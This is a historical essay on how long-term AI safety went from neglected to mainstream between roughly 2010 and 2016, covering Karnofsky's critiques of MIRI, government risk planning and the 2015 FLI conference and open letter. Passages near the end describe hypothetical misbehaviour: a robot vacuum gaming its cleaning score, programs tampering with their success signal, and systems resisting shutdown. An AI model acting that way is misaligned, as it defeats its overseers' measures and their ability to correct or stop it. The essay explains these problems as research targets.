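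One of Karnofsky's objections was that even a "Friendly" superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. If the institute built one, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked the argument for its safety. By the institute's own reasoning, a small mistake could be fatal, and there might be one in the proof, the definition of safety, or the machine's model of the world. Nobody could find such a mistake by experiment before switching the machine on.

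Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent makes the same kind of calculation and then carries out the best action itself. Nearly all existing software could work as a tool, so he expected human-level AI could too, and he criticised the institute for assuming it would be an agent.

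His remaining technical objection was that the institute's scenario was too specific. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant. In his view, narrow AI might first change the world so much that earlier theories would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

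He also criticized the institute itself, saying that it had few impressive achievements, published little research for its size, and did not set itself tests that it could fail. In 2009, somebody stole $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

Muehlhauser, the institute's director, largely accepted Karnofsky's complaints about the organisation. In the comments under Karnofsky's post, he recalled that when he phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most told him nobody there had ever asked them for advice. Yudkowsky replied that getting the mathematics right for a tool would not be much easier than for an agent, although he did not deny that a tool might be somewhat safer.

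In the same discussion, a system administrator said that whenever one of his programs answered a question reliably, he let it act with as little human input as possible, because that saved him work. Karnofsky had argued that only a reckless programmer in search of power would turn a very capable tool into an agent. The administrator's example suggests that a programmer could do so just for convenience.

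Karnofsky's objections were not arguments against working on long-term AI safety. His first implied that the problem was harder than the institute believed. He also described reducing the risk of human extinction as a relatively promising cause for donors, and advised people who cared about it to save their money for better organisations in future. But there were hardly any other organisations to fund in 2012, and the money donors saved would not pay for research in the meantime.

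### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, Karnofsky later explained that he had originally held back because he felt unqualified to judge the institute's ideas, so he gave most weight to how few people with relevant expertise endorsed them. He assumed that an important topic would have a community of experts somewhere, and that these experts had strong counterarguments they were not bothering to publish. He then came to suspect that the difference between tools and agents was one of these counterarguments.

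In an email exchange with Karnofsky and Yudkowsky in early 2014, Muehlhauser listed quick tests that a busy person could apply to MIRI, including whether its researchers had normal credentials, whether it submitted its arguments to peer review, and whether accomplished academics agreed with it. Most outsiders judge unfamiliar claims in roughly this way, and it is usually sensible. Muehlhauser admitted that MIRI failed most of these tests, and concluded that academics therefore could not take the issue seriously enough to examine it in detail.

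Academic posts and grants help people gain credentials, peer-reviewed papers and academic allies. A donor who withheld money until an organization had these things therefore helped prevent it from getting them. Karnofsky's caution unintentionally had much the same effect as the NSF's requirement for a convincing proposal. MIRI was partly responsible too, since it could have submitted more papers to journals without a grant.

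Karnofsky began to change his mind in 2013, when he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues were uninterested in MIRI's topics or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious. They did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks. In January 2014 GiveWell began the investigation for which it interviewed Russell and Dietterich. By June he guessed that the inactivity did not come from "justified confidence that action is not needed now".

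*Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind more than anything before it. He had skimmed the book before publication and found its message very similar to what MIRI had been saying for years, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead it attracted much favourable attention, and Russell agreed publicly that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms persuasive, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools. Friends in the field told him many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

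Early in 2015, reports from a conference on AI safety convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist. He concluded that no academic field could claim to be the main source of expertise on the subject, because it combined technical and social questions, did not bear directly on any recognisable near-term problem, and belonged to no particular branch of computer science. He had spent years looking for an expert to consult, and his conclusion is close to Russell's complaint about the missing framework.

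He had technical reasons as well. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward, seemed likely to make agents easier to build than tools. Deep learning made it harder to see how a program reached its answers, which weakened his hope that a tool could explain its answers to users. MIRI had also become better organised.

His social circle had changed too. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at FHI, and he listed the risk of an echo chamber among his reservations. He considered his friends' effect on him relatively minor, but people are poor judges of such influences. From 2007 he knew people who worried about AI, yet he remained unconvinced for most of the next seven years, which gives some support to his account.

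In 2016 Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. His biggest doubt had long been whether useful work was possible so far in advance. He still thought that AI able to transform the world as much as the industrial revolution might be more than a century away, but he saw at least a 10 per cent chance of it within 20 years. Conversations with researchers had also convinced him that some technical problems were worth working on immediately. One was how to design a program that pursues its real goal rather than tampering with the signal that measures its success.

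His explanation for the neglect was similar to Russell's and Dietterich's. He wrote that AI and machine learning, "culturally and institutionally", gave researchers little incentive to engage with the risks. He also knew of government funders who were interested but appeared to "operate under heavy constraints", though he did not name the funders or describe the constraints. Steinhardt had told GiveWell three years earlier that public policy and legal issues limited government funders more than private ones, so private donors could do things that the government could not.

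Many strong academics had applied in 2015 to the first dedicated grant programme for AI safety, which suggests that Dietterich was right about the effect of offering money. But money could not immediately make up for years in which few people had worked on the subject. Karnofsky saw relatively few grants that Open Philanthropy could make straight away, and he expected AI safety to take more of its senior staff's time that year than any other cause.

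## Why did governments leave it alone?

Besides funding research, a government could have commissioned a study of long-term AI safety, assigned an official to follow the subject, or prepared rules for far more capable systems. Before 2016, almost none did. Officials rarely record why they ignore a subject, so documents support only some of the usual explanations. The others are inferences from how governments normally work.

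### What governments did about AI from 2010 to 2015

Most government policy on AI in these years was meant to promote its development. In 2011 President Obama launched the National Robotics Initiative, which paid for research on robots that work alongside people. In 2014 the European Commission started a robotics partnership with industry.

Governments also made rules for products that companies were ready to test or sell. Nevada passed the first American state law on driverless cars in 2011. The next year, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to open the country's airspace to civilian drones, and the European Commission proposed a data protection law that would limit when organisations could let computers alone make important decisions about people.

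Officials looked furthest ahead on weapons. On 21 November 2012 the US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, the first policy by any country on fully autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). Such weapons, which did not yet exist, would select and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic had published a report on the subject two days before the directive, but the department had almost certainly started writing its policy before then.

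The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers had to test each weapon under realistic conditions, test it again after any change, and give operators clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. A few uses, such as defending a base against a sudden attack, needed only the normal approval. Weapons for any other use needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces used them.

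The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons was meant to keep a particular weapon from hitting the wrong target or falling into an enemy's hands, though some of its requirements sound like long-term AI safety. Testers had to look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", and designers had to reduce the chance of losing control of the system. The directive exempted autonomous software for cyber operations, although a very capable AI system might do much of its harm through computer networks. The department updated the directive in January 2023 and kept the requirement for human judgment.

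The United Nations took up the subject soon afterwards. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, its special rapporteur on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on lethal autonomous weapons. Later that year the members of a treaty on conventional weapons agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts, which took place in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, according to the UN disarmament office's *2014 Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Nations confront killer robots challenge* reports that 87 countries took part. They had no mandate to negotiate, and the chairman's only task afterwards was to report what people had said. Matthew Waxman, a law professor who spoke there, told the Arms Control Association that many states thought existing international law already provided a robust framework.

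Governments could discuss fully autonomous weapons before anyone had built them, but that topic had several advantages that long-term AI safety lacked. Russell told GiveWell in 2014 that the weapons required only the combination of a few existing technologies. Defence ministries were clearly responsible for them, diplomats could already meet under an existing treaty, and campaigners were pressing for a ban.

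### Expert advice

When officials want to know whether a technology is dangerous, they usually ask the people who build it. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3* (2015) explains that British officials compiled their list of national emergencies by consulting experts inside and outside government. An official who asked a leading AI researcher about loss of control in 2010 would probably have heard the opinion of the AAAI panel. As Russell summarised it for GiveWell, the panel mainly concluded that nobody needed to worry yet, because the technology was still so distant.

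The documents show that governments relied on experts and that the experts saw little urgency. They don't show that any official asked experts about long-term AI safety, so the connection between the two is an inference. By 2014, different experts would also have given different answers. Russell thought the reasons for putting off the subject had weakened over the previous five to ten years, because progress had accelerated in many areas of AI.

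A few people in government did know about the concern. In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Carl Shulman on September 25, 2013* (2013), Shulman, a research associate of FHI, named Jason Matheny as someone who had written on several catastrophic risks. Matheny had been a scholar at FHI and was by then a programme manager at IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. In Britain, the government's chief scientific adviser published a volume of evidence with his 2014 annual report, including a chapter by Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord of Oxford on existential risks from emerging technologies. The chapter showed officials who read it that academics took the concern seriously, but no AI policy followed from it.

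### No department in charge

Transport departments dealt with driverless cars, aviation regulators with drones, and data protection authorities with privacy. No department was similarly responsible for long-term AI safety, which concerned machines that did not yet exist and might affect every area of policy. Science ministries could have taken on the subject, but their main interest in AI was promoting it.

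British emergency planning shows how much it mattered to have a department responsible for a risk. The government named a lead department for each type of emergency on its register, which oversaw policy day to day and would coordinate the response. Nobody had this duty for loss of control of an AI system. Russell thought the lack of an international body for AI policy had delayed discussion even of autonomous weapons.

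It is well documented that nobody in government was responsible for long-term AI safety, but it is less clear that this caused the neglect. Governments usually put somebody in charge of a problem only after deciding that it matters. They can also manage without a single body in charge when they want to. For example, antibiotic resistance concerned doctors, farmers and vets, so the British government set up a steering group of several departments and agencies to oversee its work on the problem.

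### Technology assessment

In 1972, the US Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment to advise its committees on the likely effects of new technologies. It stopped funding the office in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting Congress's own costs. After that, members had fewer independent specialists to tell them what AI might do in thirty years.

The idea that the closure contributed to the neglect of AI safety is speculation, and there are reasons to doubt it. The office generally studied subjects that congressional committees requested, so a committee would first have had to take an interest. It had also existed throughout the AI boom of the 1980s without making loss of control a political issue. The British and German parliaments both had technology assessment offices between 2010 and 2015, and their governments did no more about long-term AI safety than the American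 one.

### How the British risk register worked

Britain had one of the most developed systems for deciding which dangers to prepare for. Civil servants had carried out a classified National Risk Assessment since 2005, and they also produced a public version, the National Risk Register. The Cabinet Office's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies 2010 edition* said that few if any other countries had anything as well established and wide in scope.

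The register covered only the following five years. The Cabinet Office said that "separate programmes of work" dealt with longer-term and global risks, such as climate change. It also told local emergency planners that putting a great deal of effort into very unlikely risks was probably not the best use of their time, which is sensible advice for a fire service deciding what equipment to buy.

Officials also listed only events and left out long-term trends. In 2015 they gave "technological advances" as an example of a trend, along with climate change and resistance to antibiotics. An event, such as a flood, happens on a particular day and requires a response. AI's gradual improvement was a trend, and loss of control would become an event only at the end of it.

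The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 1* (2015) also sets a minimum likelihood of 1 in 20,000 over five years. This is a low bar, and the register included some very unlikely events. The least likely events on the 2013 edition's scale were about 10,000 times less likely than the most likely, according to *The National Risk Register's Value to Business and Communities*, an article from RUSI, a London defence institute.

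Suppose an official working on the 2015 edition of the register had tried to include loss of control. She might have guessed a 1 per cent chance of human-level AI within five years and, if it came, a 5 per cent chance that it would far exceed human abilities within the same five years. For the chance of a catastrophe after that, she could have used 8 per cent, the average estimate that the most-cited researchers gave Müller and Bostrom. That estimate fits only roughly, because they were asked about the long-run effects of human-level AI. Multiplying the three gives 0.00004, or 1 in 25,000, which is just below the register's threshold for inclusion.

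If she had guessed 2 per cent for the first number, the result would have been 1 in 12,500 and the risk would have qualified. She had no good way to choose between 1 and 2 per cent. For floods, her colleagues could use historical records and computer models. For terrorism, they relied more on judgment, but they could still consider what real groups wanted to do and could do. She had no past incidents or existing machine to study. Under the official procedure, she also had to exclude "highly implausible scenarios" before choosing a reasonable worst case, so a sceptical colleague could have removed hers before anyone calculated its probability.

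The enormous size of the possible disaster would not have helped her much. British officials scored each event's impact from 0 to 5 on five measures (deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact) and took the average. Human extinction could therefore score no more than 5, the same as any smaller disaster that reached the top of all five scales. An ordinary calculation of expected harm multiplies the chance of an event by the number of deaths, so a very large number of deaths can make up for a very small chance.

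Shulman pointed out to GiveWell that the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, assumed that humanity had a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying out each year. Over five years that comes to about 1 in 200, a hundred times the minimum for the register. But the number was an assumption used to decide how much weight to give to future people. It wasn't based on any particular event, so emergency planners had no specific risk to list.

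The official is imaginary, but the rest is documented. The 2015 edition describes about 80 types of event that met the legal definition of an emergency, and mentions a reserve list of about 40 more that might meet it in future. The government did not publish the reserve list in that edition, so some form of AI accident could have been on it, though this is unlikely.

### Did the registers cause the neglect?

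A longer time horizon would not have been enough to make AI a priority. In 2010 the British government also carried out a National Security Risk Assessment, which looked 20 years ahead and included events overseas. The UK government's *Fact Sheet 2* lists the 15 resulting priorities, from international terrorism to interruptions in the supply of food and minerals, and none concerned AI. Officials gave the most weight to risks that were both more likely and more damaging, and they chose the top four as priorities for the next five years.

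The American equivalent, *The Strategic National Risk Assessment in Support of PPD 8* (Department of Homeland Security, 2011), had similar limits. It covered 23 types of event, including hurricanes, dam failures and two kinds of cyber attack, and again none involved loss of control of AI. It counted only events with a distinct beginning and end, though it said later editions should also cover trends. It acknowledged that where it relied on historical data, it might have missed rare events with very serious consequences, particularly technological accidents.

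The British government's response to antibiotic resistance is the best evidence against blaming the registers, because it shows that a risk didn't have to be on the register for the government to act. Officials left antibiotic resistance off because it, too, was a long-term trend. The government still published a five-year strategy in 2013, and the prime minister commissioned an independent international review in July 2014.

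There was more evidence about the risk from antibiotic resistance than about the risk from AI. Doctors were already treating patients whose infections did not respond to drugs, and scientists could project future numbers from those cases. The government estimated that a widespread outbreak of resistant blood infections might affect 200,000 people in Britain and kill 80,000 of them. Nobody could make a similar estimate for AI. The National Risk Register therefore explains why emergency planners ignored AI risk, but not why the rest of the government did. The register's format could also change, since the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023 edition* (2023) has a separate section on chronic risks.

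### Elections and future generations

Politicians who prevent a disaster often get little credit, because voters don't see a disaster that didn't happen. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, a 2009 article by the political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra, compared federal spending on natural disasters with votes in American presidential elections. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on preparation reduced future damage by about $15.

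If voters ignored cheap protection against floods and storms, which many of them had lived through, they were unlikely to reward protection against AI systems that did not yet exist. This is an inference from Healy and Malhotra's study of voters' behaviour after natural disasters. No comparable evidence shows that a politician considered AI safety and rejected it because it would win no votes.

People who have not been born cannot vote. Shulman told GiveWell that governments sometimes accept costs now for the sake of later generations, for example to keep pensions stable or limit climate change, but rarely apply the principle consistently. Some economists, such as William Nordhaus, think governments are right not to apply it consistently. Nordhaus argued that if future people counted for a great deal, people today would also have to save and invest much more of their income, which they would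 not accept.

This argument matters less for AI than it first seems, because respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey typically expected human-level AI around 2040. A voter who was 30 in 2013 would be about 57 by then, so she had a selfish reason to care about it. Future generations become important only when somebody asks how much worse extinction would be than a disaster that kills most people but lets civilisation recover.

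### A global public good

Preventing a worldwide catastrophe benefits every country, including those that contribute nothing. Suppose Britain could pay £100 million for research that would reduce the risk from AI by an amount worth £1 billion to the world. Britain has a little under 1 per cent of the world's people, so its share of the benefit would be less than £10 million, and it would lose more than £90 million on the research. Other countries of similar size would face the same choice, and each could hope that another country would pay.

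A country keeps more of the benefits of ordinary AI research, such as new companies and better weapons, than it does of safety research. Dario Amodei suggested to Open Philanthropy that advanced AI might eventually run much of a country's military strategy, and that a rival who foresaw this might find it threatening enough to upset nuclear deterrence. A government facing that prospect would have a strong reason to develop AI faster and a much weaker one to fund safety research that would benefit every country.

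Standard economics predicts that governments will spend too little on a public good because each can leave the cost to others, but there is no evidence that this influenced any decision before 2016. A government has to know about a danger before it can make that choice, and most apparently did not know about this one. The public-good problem was probably more important as a reason to expect too little spending even after governments had noticed the danger.

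Asteroids are a useful test of this explanation and of the one about elections. An asteroid more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth roughly once every 500,000 years, so the chance within any five years is about 1 in 100,000, too low to be included in the British register. Stopping one would benefit the whole world, and isn't likely to win a president an election. Yet Congress asked NASA in the 1990s to find most of the large asteroids that come near the Earth, and American taxpayers paid for most of the search.

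Shulman thought asking governments for money had worked well for asteroids because astronomers already had methods that only needed more funding, and because a badly designed policy would not make an impact more likely. With AI, nobody could have told Congress what to fund, and the wrong policy might have done harm. Asteroids had also left craters, which proved that they sometimes hit the Earth.

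### The case against early regulation

Governments may have been right to hold back from regulation. Open Philanthropy took the danger seriously and was considering whether to spend money on it, but its 2015 review said that both the risks and the policy options were poorly understood and that "advocating for regulation would be premature". It also worried that its own support for research on AI risk might lead to regulation too early, which could be counterproductive.

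A useful law would have been very difficult to draft. Lawmakers would first have had to decide whether rules should apply to software, hardware, projects or individuals, and how to check that developers were complying. The Future of Life Institute included these questions in its 2015 call for proposals for centres that would study AI policy. A law passed in 2012 might have required developers to prove mathematically that their programs were safe, as some at MIRI hoped to do for a superintelligence. Nobody knew how to do this for a neural network that recognised photographs, so such a law could have stopped harmless work without making later systems any safer.

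A bad law might also have set researchers against the whole subject, since many already took warnings about AI as attacks on their field. Shulman gave nuclear weapons as an example of a field where some of the policies under consideration could increase the risk. Open Philanthropy nonetheless guessed that careful study would make unwarranted regulation less likely, because governments might regulate AI eventually anyway and would do it better with good advice. It also thought politicians would feel less need to step in if they saw computer scientists taking the risks seriously.

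Waiting is risky because a technology may be much harder to control once people depend on it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in 1980. Early on, a government can easily change a technology's direction but does not know what harm the technology will do. By the time it knows, change has become expensive. Russell feared something similar for AI. He told GiveWell that once the technology existed, there might be a race to improve and deploy it, as with nuclear weapons, and regulators might struggle to keep up.

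He was more hopeful about enforcement. He thought building a very advanced AI system would take significant infrastructure and expertise, whereas nearly anyone could splice genes into bacteria in a basic laboratory. If so, governments would find advanced AI easier to police than engineered diseases, and a government that waited could still have something to inspect. That would make waiting less dangerous, if officials watched closely enough to know when to start.

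Open Philanthropy also considered the objection that any early work, including research, might be wasted. The largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, so other people might do the most important work later, when they understood the danger better. Open Philanthropy replied that some researchers gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI within ten years, and that a mature research effort could take years to build.

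Shulman told GiveWell that Richard Posner, an American judge who had written a book on catastrophes, thought the risk from AI was potentially severe but distant. Posner therefore thought governments should only do research, rather than regulate, until the situation became clearer or the technology came closer. A few analysts following progress in AI would have cost very little and would not have stopped anyone from building anything. The case against early regulation is strong, but it does not justify the absence of such analysts.

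## How did a few organisations get researchers to listen?

Officials relied on expert opinion, so anyone who wanted governments to take long-term AI safety seriously had to persuade AI researchers first. A small group of academics and donors began doing this around 2013, and most of their success came in the year after July 2014. They got respected AI researchers to speak for long-term AI safety instead of philosophers and futurists. They also described the subject so broadly that few researchers had a reason to object.

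### Two new organisations

Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped to create Skype (CSER, 2017). Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* dates the launch to July 2013. The centre studied risks that could lead to human extinction, including AI.

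Tallinn was already a major donor to MIRI. Rees had scientific standing and was clearly not a singularity enthusiast. According to Burden and colleagues, he had written in an earlier book that Vinge and Kurzweil were at or beyond the edge of the "visionary fringe", and had compared belief in a coming singularity to belief in the Rapture.

CSER could not do much research at first because it began hiring only in 2015, after winning several large grants. Before then, its main assets were its Cambridge affiliation and its well-known advisers, including Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and the Harvard geneticist George Church.

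The Future of Life Institute (FLI), run by volunteers, started in Boston in spring 2014. Its founders included Tallinn, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics. FLI was also concerned with existential risk in general, but focused mainly on human-level AI. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Life Institute*, the speakers at its launch event included Church, Tallinn and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics.

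None of FLI's founders was an established AI researcher, and Tallinn's part in MIRI, CSER and FLI shows how few people were behind this activity. But the new organisations had professors at Cambridge and MIT, and unlike MIRI they did not have to justify a history of blog posts and singularity conferences to computer scientists.

In April 2014 Stephen Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek published a short article for the general public, prompted by the science fiction film *Transcendence*. They wrote that people would surely prepare if a superior alien civilisation sent word that it would arrive in a few decades, yet hardly anyone outside a few small non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the effects of advanced AI. One of those institutes was Tegmark's own. Hawking, Tegmark and Wilczek were physicists, so Russell was the only one of the four likely to have much influence with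 AI researchers.

### *Superintelligence* and the warnings of 2014

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the summer of 2014. He argued that a machine might go from human-level ability to something far greater very quickly, and that the first machine to do so might gain enough power to decide the future by itself. A harmless-sounding goal could then be fatal. In one of his examples, a machine's only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. The machine turns the Solar System, including people's bodies, into hardware for the calculation.

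Most of these ideas were at least several years old. The third edition of Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook, published in December 2009, had mentioned Friendly AI and cited Yudkowsky, but this started little discussion. Bostrom collected the arguments in one university press book, so researchers who wanted to criticise them no longer had to search through years of blog posts. Open Philanthropy called the book the most detailed argument for this risk, but declined to endorse all of it.

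Famous people soon repeated the warning in much simpler terms. In October 2014 Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat", and in December Hawking told the BBC that advanced AI could end the human race. Bill Gates wrote in January 2015 that he did not understand why some people were not concerned.

Academic journals were too slow to have done much to bring about the change. Miles Brundage of Arizona State University reviewed the book for *Futures* in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). He submitted the review in September 2014, and the journal accepted it the following July. In those ten months, FLI held a conference, published an open letter and chose its first grants.

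Russell replied to Bostrom's critics in November 2014 in *The Myth of AI*, a discussion on the website Edge. According to CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), he conceded that nobody had proved AI would be the end of the world, but said it was enough to argue convincingly that the possibility was more than infinitesimal. He thought critics had refuted many weak arguments but left the stronger ones, by Omohundro and Bostrom, largely unchallenged. He also dismissed the fear that people who raised the risk would call for regulation of basic research, an approach he considered misguided. Instead, he wanted the field to change its goal from pure intelligence to intelligence that is provably aligned with human values, and to treat this as part of its ordinary work, as nuclear fusion researchers treat containment.

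Open Philanthropy thought the Edge discussion broadly represented the arguments against taking the risk seriously, and found those arguments mostly unconvincing. It agreed with Russell that many critics had attacked the idea of a conscious machine with hostile emotions, which Bostrom had not described. But only two of the 18 people who responded to the opening essay, Russell himself and Rodney Brooks, were prominent AI researchers. The others included the physicist Lee Smolin, the psychologist Steven Pinker and several writers, so AI researchers may have had stronger objections than the discussion contained.

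### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI held a conference called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges" in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven people on the organising committee, including Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook; all three founders of DeepMind; and Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the AAAI panel. Nobody on the committee worked for MIRI or FHI. Tallinn, FLI and CSER funded the event and helped organise it.

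The caption of the group photograph names 79 people. At least four of them had sat on the AAAI panel (Selman, Mitchell, Dietterich and David Parkes), and about ten came from MIRI or FHI, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Dietterich was by then president of AAAI. The group also included economists, philosophers, law professors, Google's general counsel and Musk.

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun, the best-known pioneers of deep learning, do not appear among the participants in the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *The Future of AI* (2015), and neither does Etzioni, who later commissioned the poll of AAAI Fellows. FLI may have invited them, but the conference drew more people from the established AI societies and DeepMind than from the academic leadership of deep learning.

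FLI admitted no journalists to the conference, and participants could not repeat each other's remarks without permission. According to *Slides online from The Future of AI*, a post on LessWrong, FLI did not make the conference public until it was over. Researchers could therefore discuss superintelligence without being named in news stories illustrated with the Terminator.

The programme also gave people other reasons to come. Its five three-hour sessions were an opening overview, followed by one each on the economic effects of AI, how and when somebody might create human-level AI, the intelligence explosion, and law and ethics. Only the session on the intelligence explosion, late on the Sunday, dealt mainly with long-term safety. The organisers asked speakers in the session on human-level AI to leave questions about machines' goals until then. Each afternoon had more than two hours free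 for informal discussion on the beach.

Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk spoke in the session on the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky, Vinge, Shane Legg of DeepMind and Murray Shanahan of Imperial College joined the panel. Six years earlier, in 2009, Selman had helped write the report that recorded the AAAI panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion. The AAAI panel had included no one from MIRI, but by July 2015 Selman and Russell were both research advisers to MIRI. Selman may not have changed his mind much, since he may not have shared the doubts he reported as chairman.

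Nate Soares attended the conference for MIRI, expecting to have to defend the idea that superintelligent machines were dangerous. Instead, he wrote in MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015), he found "a rapidly-formed consensus that many challenges lie ahead" and a shared wish to work on them. He called the conference the turning point. Soares published this account the day before MIRI started a fundraising campaign, so he had a reason to make the conference sound historic, and the rule against quoting people makes his impression hard to check.

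Tegmark (2015) wrote in *Let's Get Prepared!* that most of the AI researchers at the conference thought machines would more likely than not reach human-level ability at all cognitive tasks "during our lifetime". He did not explain how their views were collected, but his claim is close to survey results. The machine learning researchers who responded to Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey gave a 50 per cent chance of this happening within 45 years.

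Participants publicly agreed only that AI was progressing steadily, that its effects on society would grow, and that researchers should do more to make those effects good. They announced no common view on how likely people were to lose control of AI.

### "Robust and beneficial"

FLI published that agreement shortly afterwards as an open letter, with a longer document on research priorities attached. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, Russell, Tegmark and FHI's Daniel Dewey wrote the first drafts of both. The signatories recommended more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial".

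*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), the later published version of the longer document, explained what "robust" and "beneficial" meant. AI should benefit society, and it should be robust, meaning that people can count on those benefits: "our AI systems must do what we want them to do." Both Yudkowsky and an engineer working on the brakes of a driverless car could agree with that.

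"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" divides the research into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term priorities cover jobs, law, ethics and computer science. The paper groups the computer science under four headings (verification, validity, security and control) and uses the same four for the long-term priorities.

| Heading | Short-term example | Long-term example |
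|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving that a self-driving car's software obeys formal rules | Proving things about a system that rewrites itself many times |
| Validity | A vacuum cleaner that follows its instructions and leaves the floor dirty | Getting a very capable system to learn what people value |
| Security | Protecting AI systems from hackers | Building "containers" for a system that may itself misbehave |
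| Control | Handing a car back safely to its driver | Designing a system that does not resist being switched off |

A proof that a system is correct shows that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. Even if the proof is sound, the system can do harm, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ was the wrong requirement. For example, a designer who wants a clean floor might tell a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can empty its own container, it can score very well by repeatedly dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning it up again.

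The vacuum cleaner example illustrates the same mistake as Wiener's bottle factory and Bostrom's paperclip story. A researcher who thought paperclip machines absurd could accept it without embarrassment, because it came from Russell and Norvig's textbook. It was then easy to ask what harm the same mistake would do in a much more powerful machine.

Some of the long-term problems have no everyday equivalent. One is how a self-improving system could prove that each new version of itself is safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that a consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A machine therefore cannot prove in the obvious way that a successor using equally strong logic will reason reliably. Russell and colleagues said it was not yet clear whether anyone could overcome this limit. MIRI had written much of the work they cited here, and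 its researchers wrote at least eight of the papers in the document's references.

Russell and colleagues justified spending money on such distant problems by comparing the research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though the house will probably not burn down. They argued that the research was worth funding if the chance of very capable AI was more than negligible, and they thought few people would confidently call it negligible. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine", less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

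The comparison with insurance leaves out an objection to early work. An insurance policy pays out if the house burns down, but nobody knew whether research done in 2015 would be useful for a machine built in 2045. Many researchers could have accepted the whole argument about probability and still doubted the value of starting then.

Russell and colleagues also presented their programme as a continuation of the AAAI panel's work. They quoted the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion and then its recommendation that researchers study the idea properly, so readers who remembered only the scepticism learned of the recommendation too.

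### Who signed, and what did they mean by it?

The letter soon had more than 5,000 signatures, and later more than 8,000. Hawking, Musk, Russell and Norvig signed, as did leading figures in AAAI and researchers at DeepMind, Facebook and Vicarious, a Californian AI company. The total is higher than the roughly 7,000 members of the IEEE's Computational Intelligence Society, so many of the signatories were probably not AI researchers, and the names of the prominent researchers are better evidence of support among AI researchers than the total is.

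The letter's signatures are hard to interpret, because someone worried about unemployment or software bugs could sign it sincerely and still think that work on superintelligence was a waste of time. One signatory, writing in Slate, described the letter as a request for a change in AI research priorities, but others may have seen only a reasonable statement that AI should be useful.

Open Philanthropy did not know how many signatories thought loss of control deserved research, but it argued that the answer hardly affected its own decision. If they did, experts were endorsing the concern. If they did not, they had signed without objecting to a part of the document they disagreed with, which was also worrying because it suggested that people well placed to examine the question were not doing so.

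The second half of this argument is weak. People sign open letters because they support the main point, and few would publicly disclaim one topic near the end of a long attachment. By Open Philanthropy's reasoning, no pattern of signatures could have counted against the concern. The 2016 survey is much better evidence, because Grace and colleagues asked about the long-term problem directly. Many signatories probably agreed with its typical respondent that the problem was important but that working on it was not the best use of a researcher's time.

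Even so, the vague wording was useful. A doctoral student who wanted to work on long-term safety could now show a sceptical supervisor a list of open problems and an accompanying letter signed by AAAI's leaders. Later in January AAAI held its first workshop on AI and ethics, where Soares and colleagues presented *Corrigibility*, their paper on the shutdown button. The IJCAI and NIPS conferences planned sessions on safety for later in the year.

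Journalists described the letter in less careful terms than its drafters had used. Tegmark complained that within a day the media had called it "apocalyptic" and a warning of a robot uprising. Some people also called the research programme "anti-AI", which Russell and colleagues vigorously rejected.

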